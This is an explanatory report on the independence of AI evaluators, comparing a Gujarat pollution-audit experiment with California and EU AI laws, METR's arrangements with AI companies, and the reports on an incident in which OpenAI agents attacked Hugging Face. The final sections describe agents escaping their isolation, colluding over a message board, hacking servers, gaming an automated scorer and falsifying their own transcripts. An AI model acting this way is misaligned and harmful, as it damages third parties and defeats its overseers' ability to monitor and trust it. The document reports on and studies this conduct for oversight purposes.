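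The false readings also clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates in boiler exhaust, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and 73% of the auditors' readings were between 112.5 and 150. The colleges found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

Clustering just below a limit can be innocent. Plants may clean their exhaust only as much as the law requires, or the regulator may have chosen a limit that most plants can just meet. In either case, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. The colleges also found very low readings more often than the auditors had. An auditor who wanted to make a client look good would have no reason to hide a very low reading, so some auditors had probably written down a plausible number without measuring anything.

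### The reform and its effect on false readings

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system, and the other 240 kept the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
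- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others received 40,000 or 35,000.

If each visit had a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who made up the readings on ten visits had about an 11% chance of avoiding a recheck on all of them (0.8¹⁰).

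| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant really was | 66% | 92% |

Duflo and colleagues report that false readings fell by 23 percentage points, which implies the 5% in the first row. The last row follows from their figures if auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Under the usual system, about 65% of readings above the limit passed the audit, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of compliance. Under the reform, about 14% passed, so the ratio rose to about 7.

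The reform worked by changing how firms reported, not by attracting more honest ones. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Comparing each firm with itself, the researchers found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the reform. The same firm could be a fairly good Verifier for one plant and a poor one for another, depending on who had hired it, even though a certificate of its competence would have been identical in both cases.

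### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the reform, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Extremely high readings at a few plants in the usual system account for part of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to about 0.11.

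The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because honest audits put them at greater risk of penalties. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or had its power cut off more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

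The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. They warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform mattered

Every plant in the reformed group received random assignment of auditors, central payment, rechecks and bonuses together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It therefore does not show whether a regulator could get the same results by using rechecks while letting plants choose their auditors, or by assigning auditors randomly without paying for rechecks.

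Evidence about the individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but it is a comparison over time, so anything else that changed at those plants that January could also explain the jump. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants in the usual system after an unexpected recheck there.

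The parts may also depend on each other. An unchecked auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will win more business, which weakens the effect of rechecks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work has a reason to skip it. For these reasons, Duflo and colleagues expected some parts to have little effect on their own.

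### Differences between a smokestack and an AI model

The experiment is strong evidence that a paying client can corrupt an outside check, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens to AI evaluators or whether the same reform would work for them.

A second team can repeat a wastewater measurement with the same equipment and procedure, but AI evaluators may disagree about which test to run, and a model's developer often controls the only way to run it. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, while few organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. A small market could make evaluators more careful about their reputations, but Duflo and colleagues point to American financial auditing and credit ratings, where a few large firms dominated and reporting was still unreliable.

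The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant. Honest evaluations of AI systems may have less effect if nobody can act on a bad result. The experiment lasted only two years, so it cannot show whether auditors would eventually have colluded with the people who rechecked them.

### California's SB 813

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law creates a category of AI auditor called an independent verification organization, which the state designates as having expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the senator who wrote the bill, the law takes effect on January 1 and the framework is voluntary. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the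 criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing it.

SB 813 lets an AI company pay the organization that assesses it "reasonable market rates", but prohibits payment that depends on the result. This removes one of the incentives in Gujarat, where plants could make the fee depend on the readings. The company can still hire a different evaluator next time, which is enough to reward leniency. The agency must consider whether an organization manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. It can also remove an organization that misrepresents its findings. Gujarat's regulator could remove dishonest auditors too, but that threat did little until somebody rechecked their work, which SB 813 does not require.

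The law also gives these organizations no right to access a company's models or records. They must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding and governance, but they do not have to include the results of their assessments.

A favorable audit can help the company that commissioned it. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. This encourages careful companies to seek audits, but it also encourages careless ones to look for lenient auditors. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry could help customers recognize qualified auditors, but certification did not prevent lenient audits in Gujarat.

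Companies may also find their auditors through an intermediary. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of fabricating evidence for security certifications and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. The American Bazaar also quotes the accuser's claim that Delve itself generated the auditors' conclusions. IANS treats these allegations as unproven, and an anonymous accusation is weak evidence of what a company did. But the same conflict of interest could arise at any firm that sells fast certification and also recommends the auditor, because the firm has a reason to recommend one who rarely objects.

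### METR and the companies it evaluates

METR, the nonprofit evaluator at the center of OpenAI's dispute with its safety researchers, has largely avoided the problem of being paid by the companies it evaluates. METR says it is funded by donations, has not accepted money from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of companies that build the most advanced models. But it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from those companies.

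METR's inquiry into OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much an investigation can depend on the company being investigated, even when that company pays no fee. During a test that July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

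METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. The credits were worth less than 1% of that, so METR could probably have afforded them. But the credits tied the inquiry to OpenAI's technology. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that they paid for a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If such a model judges others in its family leniently, its summary could mislead the investigators without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

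METR could not have replaced its access so easily. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and supplied the transcripts. The investigators first had two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. This is evidence that OpenAI wanted a better inquiry, but it could have refused.

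OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Since most of the evidence came from inside the company, this gave it a great deal of control over the published report. The main protection for readers is METR's statement at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. METR therefore judged what counted as important, although OpenAI decided what to remove.

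METR also disclosed its worry that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and acknowledged that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that METR's future access and free credits were "entirely dependent on OpenAI’s goodwill", and that nobody should call the report independent.

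METR's report does add something to OpenAI's own account, because METR examined more than a thousand transcripts and could have reported conclusions that OpenAI disliked. Still, the closest parallel with Gujarat is that an AI evaluator could lose next year's access by reporting a problem, just as an auditor there could lose next year's fee by reporting a violation.

METR's dealings with Anthropic suggest that criticism does not always have this effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which reviewed two sections of the company's next risk report that autumn. In October, METR also published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.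 This is encouraging, but it is only one company's response to one critical review, and a finding that threatened a major product release would be a harder test.

An earlier assessment gave companies less control over the finished text. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. The companies could still redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details were removed without a note.

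| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The plant, which knows the date of each visit | Nobody formally, but the plant can seek a lenient auditor |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The plant, except during unannounced rechecks | Nobody formally |
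| SB 813 | The AI company | The AI company, at market rates | The AI company | The law requires no publication of results |
| METR's early 2026 risk report | METR and the companies, by agreement | METR's donors | The companies | Companies could redact or withdraw, but did not approve the text |
| METR's inquiry into OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

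### Borrowing the reform for AI evaluators

A levy on AI companies could fund evaluations in place of direct fees, and a public body could assign the evaluators. This would cost far more than the reform in Gujarat, since the credits for METR's inquiry alone were worth about 300 times the reform's estimated cost per plant. The public body would also need the legal power to require access. Otherwise a company could refuse evaluators it disliked and so, in effect, still choose its own.

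Rechecks may be easier to introduce because they don't require a large pool of evaluators. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests, and the first team wouldn't know in advance which ones. When there is no agreed right answer, the public body could measure accuracy by adapting an idea that Duflo and colleagues attribute to the economist Rahman, who proposed secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. The public body could ask an AI company to hide a known flaw in a test version of its model. An evaluator might miss the flaw because it was careless or lenient, or because it had too little access. The public body could distinguish between these explanations by giving a second evaluator fuller access to the same model.

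## Laws that let AI providers assess themselves

California's SB 813 creates a category of outside auditor but doesn't require any company to hire one. Two laws that bind AI companies also leave most of the assessment to the companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems certify their own compliance. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models write their own safety standards, and the state can penalize them for breaking those standards or misleading the public about them.

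### Internal control under the EU AI Act

The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among others.

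For every listed purpose except biometrics, the provider has to use a procedure called internal control, which involves nobody outside the company. *Annex VI*, a part of the Act, sets out the first three of these steps, and the other two complete the process:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with the Act.
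2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity that identifies the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity*, it must keep the declaration available to national authorities for 10 years and give them a copy on request.
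5. It affixes the CE mark, which European law also requires on many physical products. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, explains that software displays the mark in its user interface and documentation, and that the mark is not a certificate of quality.

In remote attestation terms, the provider is both Attester and Verifier. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* shows that the second step also consists of reading documents the provider wrote. If the provider's engineers never tested a hiring tool on older applicants, those documents may contain no sign that the tool treats them badly.

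A provider that wants to sell a high-risk system has to sign the declaration, however careful or careless its assessment was. The signature alone is therefore almost no evidence that the assessment was careful. It becomes stronger evidence only if careless providers have reason to fear that somebody will check.

### When a notified body takes part

A notified body is an organization that a member state has designated to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires one to assess some biometric systems, depending on whether the provider has applied harmonized standards, which are European technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance.

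| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed purposes other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, with harmonized standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in a product covered by certain other EU safety laws | Whoever the law for that product specifies, sometimes the manufacturer alone |

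If the standards don't exist, the Commission can issue common specifications, which serve the same purpose. Without either, a face-recognition company must have a notified body assess its system. But the provider of a hiring tool still assesses itself, even though it has no standard to use as Reference Values. The lack of a standard makes an independent opinion more useful in both cases, so the difference is hard to justify except by the shortage of assessors.

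A notified body examines the quality management system and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* also provides for continued surveillance of the quality system. The provider can usually choose any notified body, which creates the same incentive for leniency that corrupted audits in Gujarat. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the AI system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

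The 2026 amendments reduce the provider's choice in another group of cases. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns a notified body to do it on the Commission's behalf, but the provider still pays that body directly. The Gujarat reform also assigned auditors, but it paid them from a central fund and randomly rechecked their work.

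Any substantial modification requires a new assessment. Such a rule might have helped when Boeing redesigned MCAS. However, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

### Dates now in force

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for the listed purposes from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

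Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without ever assessing it under the Act. A tool intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030.

A provider can also exempt its system from the high-risk rules by concluding that the system, although it serves a listed purpose, poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system in an EU database, using a form that the amendments shortened. Authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

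### What an authority can demand

A provider that draws up the declaration assumes responsibility for meeting the requirements and must keep the declaration up to date, according to Article 47 on ai-act-law.eu. The provider remains responsible even if it makes an honest mistake in the assessment.

National authorities can demand much more than the declaration. Under *Article 74* of the EU AI Act, they get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test it. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have found testing and documentation insufficient.

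The AI Office can order a company to provide access to a system the office supervises and to explain how it works. During an inspection, its officials can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. These powers could expose omissions that an auditor of the company's signed receipts would miss, because the officials don't have to rely on records the company selected.

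Bauer Group's *Template* for a declaration warns signatories of fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for non-compliance, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading authorities. A 3% fine is a serious penalty for a large company, but as with defense contractors, its deterrent effect also depends on the chance of detection. Internal control has no step for notifying the authority of anything suspicious, so detection has to come from inspections, complaints and reports of serious incidents.

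### SB 53 and self-written standards

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives AI developers more freedom than European law, under which providers assess themselves against requirements that legislators wrote. The California law, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

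Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident has to involve the model in one of a few ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Among other topics, the framework describes how the company sets danger thresholds, responds when a model reaches one, uses outside assessors and protects model weights from theft. SB 53 doesn't prescribe the thresholds or a minimum amount of outside assessment. The company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

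When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outsiders took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. It separately sends California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

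SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. This exemption does not cover failing to follow the framework, which is a separate violation.

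| | EU internal control | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | EU legislators, with details from standards bodies | The developer |
| Who assesses compliance before release | The provider | The developer |
| Maximum penalty for non-compliance | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation |
| Who can seek the penalty | National authorities or the AI Office | California's Attorney General |

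A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. If releasing a model a few weeks early earned more than that, a violation could be profitable even if it were certain to be detected. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company broke its safety rules might drive customers away. But the fine itself is a weak deterrent. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while revising the bill. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals also included third-party audits.

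Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may be the people most likely to detect a false statement. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against them for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover attorney's fees. Unlike a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, an employee who reports an AI developer gets no share of the penalty.

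### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first public dispute over these rules began within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own system for classifying dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated "high" until it has put safeguards in place. OpenAI listed several, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

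The allegation concerned a different set of safeguards, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. The group argued that the "high" rating made these safeguards mandatory and that omitting them violated SB 53.

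OpenAI denied this and said it was confident that it complied with the law. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model had clarified the intended meaning. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

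The two interpretations require different evidence of a violation:

| Condition that triggers the extra safeguards | What a critic would have to prove |
|---|---|
| A "high" cybersecurity rating | The safeguards were missing at release |
| A "high" rating together with long-range autonomy | The safeguards were missing, and the model had long-range autonomy |

OpenAI's records could settle the question under the Midas Project's interpretation, but under OpenAI's, a critic also has to prove that the model has an ability for which no definitive test exists. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but a high rank shows only that that model outperformed its competitors. Without a stated threshold, OpenAI can reply that any score is too low or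 that the benchmark measures something else.

Vague wording also makes a statement of compliance less informative. If a company can choose between two plausible interpretations after it knows how a model performed, it can usually find one that permits the release. It would then announce compliance whether or not the safeguards were in place, and could do so without lying, so readers would learn almost nothing about the safeguards from the announcement.

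OpenAI's answer is partly persuasive. It published its interpretation with the model rather than waiting for a complaint, and the requirement it describes is sensible, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But the explanation would be more persuasive if OpenAI had published it before the "high" rating made the interpretation matter. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

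The good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statement that it complied, because a company can reasonably hold either of two plausible interpretations. The exemption would not cover the alleged violation of the framework, and a court would have to decide what the framework required to rule on that. California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and the allegation remains unproven.

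An attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face led some experts to question again whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use of its models, Fortune reported in July 2026. The attack involved later models than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is weak evidence of how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was in February.

The Midas Project objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies grade themselves by standards they write. SB 53 could reduce this problem by requiring companies to name, for each threshold, a test, a score and the safeguard that the score triggers. For example, a framework might require a specific monitoring system to be running before the release of any model that can finish a certain share of day-long tasks unaided. Outsiders could then at least agree on whether the company had kept its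 promise, though they would also need to vary the tasks because a company could still train its model to do badly on the named test.

### How well documents support their claims

Vague claims are common in AI documentation. In *From Claims to Compliance*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards, which describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University project that tests language models.

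| Support in the documents | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of claims that were well supported overall, so the uncertainty from the choice of claims is modest.

These figures measure whether the documents support their claims, not whether the claims are true. A developer that writes "we tested this model thoroughly for dangerous behavior" may have done so without describing the tests. Conversely, Volkswagen could have supported its misleading emissions figures with complete and accurate laboratory records. An unsupported claim is best treated as one that a reader can't yet assess, and safety claims lack support more often than other claims.

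The study also provides little information about how the largest AI companies report under SB 53. Stanford's researchers, not the developers, produce the HELM reports, so the study's overall figures mix self-issued claims with outside ones. Readers can usually download models on Hugging Face and test unsupported claims themselves. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, the supporting documents matter more because readers have fewer other ways to check the company's claims.

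### From public promise to legal evidence

A voluntary promise can gain legal force if other laws punish misleading statements. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, and arrange third-party evaluations. An independent committee of each company's board would review reports on these controls.

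The administration announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Signing is therefore almost no evidence that a company will keep the commitment, since all six companies gain from appearing responsible and signing requires little of them. But outsiders can ask each company whether it has such a board committee, which is a yes-or-no question.

SB 53 could also apply to later statements about the commitment. Its ban on misleading statements covers what a frontier developer says about its management of catastrophic risk in general, not only its published framework. If a developer falsely claimed that independent evaluators had tested its controls, California could argue that the claim was unlawful. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can sincerely intend to keep it and still fail.

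Federal consumer law offers another route. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes press reports that the inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so neither the disclosure nor the White House commitment prompted it. The *New York Post* reported that the agency was drafting orders that can compel companies to supply documents and executives to testify, but as of October 7, Brinsa had found no report that the FTC had sent them. The FTC has not said which violations it suspects, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

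Brinsa, a consultant, explains how the FTC might challenge safety claims. A claim is deceptive if it matters to customers and is likely to mislead those who act reasonably. Under the agency's policy, a company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The agency can therefore challenge an unsupported claim by asking what evidence the company had at the time, without necessarily having to prove that the model is unsafe. Many of the claims that Mahule graded as unsubstantiated would be hard to defend if the companies that made them had no better evidence on file.

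The policy won't reach every safety statement. A company that tells business customers its agents run in an isolated environment has made a factual claim that influences purchases, but a general statement that it takes safety seriously is too vague to test. Consumer law could therefore backfire if lawyers respond by making safety claims less specific. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring developers to publish certain information, but it leaves them a lot of freedom in the wording.

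The FTC also plans to request information from METR, whose files could show whether a company's public account matched what it told an outsider. Internal messages could reveal even more. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the incident. An FTC order could obtain such emails in full.

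Private lawsuits that go far enough can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may support or contradict its published safety claims. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in California state court in San Francisco. They allege that the attack on Hugging Face violated the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The court has not established these allegations. The plaintiffs cannot collect SB 53's penalties, which are reserved for the Attorney General.

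### The case for self-assessment

Assessors are scarce. The EU had to postpone its rules partly because standards and national authorities were late, and it has temporarily allowed notified bodies that already assess other regulated products to assess the AI in those products too. If every hiring tool had needed an outside assessment, the delay might have been longer, and small companies would have found it hardest to wait or pay. A six-month wait for an assessor could also make people less safe by delaying a provider that wanted to replace a flawed system with a better one.

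The provider also knows its system best. President Trump made a version of this argument at the White House when he said outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. Complexity does make a superficial outside review less valuable, but the certification of the 737 MAX showed that it doesn't make the developer's conclusion more trustworthy.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Liability is cheaper than assessing every system in advance, but it works only after someone has found a violation, which may be too late for a catastrophic risk. Self-assessment is easier to defend for systems whose failures are visible, limited and correctable than for the models SB 53 covers, where a single failure could kill many people.

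The AI Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed purposes. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will learn little about how well internal control works from providers' declarations, because nearly all of them will report compliance. It would learn more if notified bodies examined a random sample of self-assessed systems at public expense. If 3% of these systems had serious failures that an assessor could recognize, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling would take far fewer assessors than checking every system, and providers could not know in advance whose declaration would be tested.

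## OpenAI's and METR's reports on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private data and source code, although nobody had told them to attack the company.

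OpenAI and the evaluator METR published separate reports on the attack on August 26. OpenAI's report is a self-issued account of the company's own failure. METR's is an outside account, but its investigators worked almost entirely from material that OpenAI gave them.

### Who wrote the reports, and from what

OpenAI's technical report lists no authors. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote the other report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

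| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | April 20 to late July | June 26 to July 13, but almost entirely from July 7 |
| Time spent | About five weeks | Six days on OpenAI's premises, plus work on drafts elsewhere |
| Material | Its own systems, staff and training records | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the agents' messages, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Access to the main model | OpenAI shut it down by July 25 | None |

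A transcript records what one agent did, along with its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out as it worked.

METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. But the two reports are not independent, because OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own analysis and both organizations used OpenAI's records. If OpenAI's systems failed to record something, it would be missing from both reports.

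### What the agents did, and why

The two reports agree on the outline. Most of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. METR puts that model's share at about 95%, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a hidden string, the flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible, and both reports treat this as a major reason agents began to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198.

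Only METR gives the number of agents. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure of 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

METR's figures also help show how typical some of OpenAI's examples were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the technical report, quotes agents that refused to join the attack because it was unethical. The quotations are real, but OpenAI doesn't say how common such refusals were. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% of them quickly joined it. It also searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting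 a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

Some of the most important facts appear only in OpenAI's report. Its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Cheating and probing of the computing environment had also become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. METR could not test any of this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the training history and the later intrusion.

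The reports differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags. But they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

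METR's evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. An AI model labeled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. It labeled 97 as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in solutions or other agents' attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives are often hard to separate.

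OpenAI's post comes closer to METR's explanation than OpenAI's technical report does. The post adds that, days after finding the right flag, many agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong, since OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the flag. The difference between the explanations matters for prevention, because keeping solutions off the internet would remove the motive that OpenAI's technical report describes but do little about agents that already have the answer and want to disguise where it came from.

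Both reports improve on what outsiders could infer in July. The transcripts show that many models considered their actions cheating, whereas Fortune (2026) had suggested that they may not have. METR found that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The reports seem to contradict each other on whether agents succeeded in altering their records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had made the record show something other than what happened. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but writes that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

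Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to erase earlier entries, which METR also never saw succeed. Neither report resolves this. METR's claim deserves more weight for now, because METR describes specific altered entries and OpenAI reviewed several drafts before publication. The falsified entries METR found were small experiments, so they do not undermine METR's main conclusions. However, signing the transcripts would not have exposed them.

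### Findings that rest on OpenAI's records

METR's main figures all depend on records that OpenAI supplied.

| METR's finding | Record it rests on | What METR took from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
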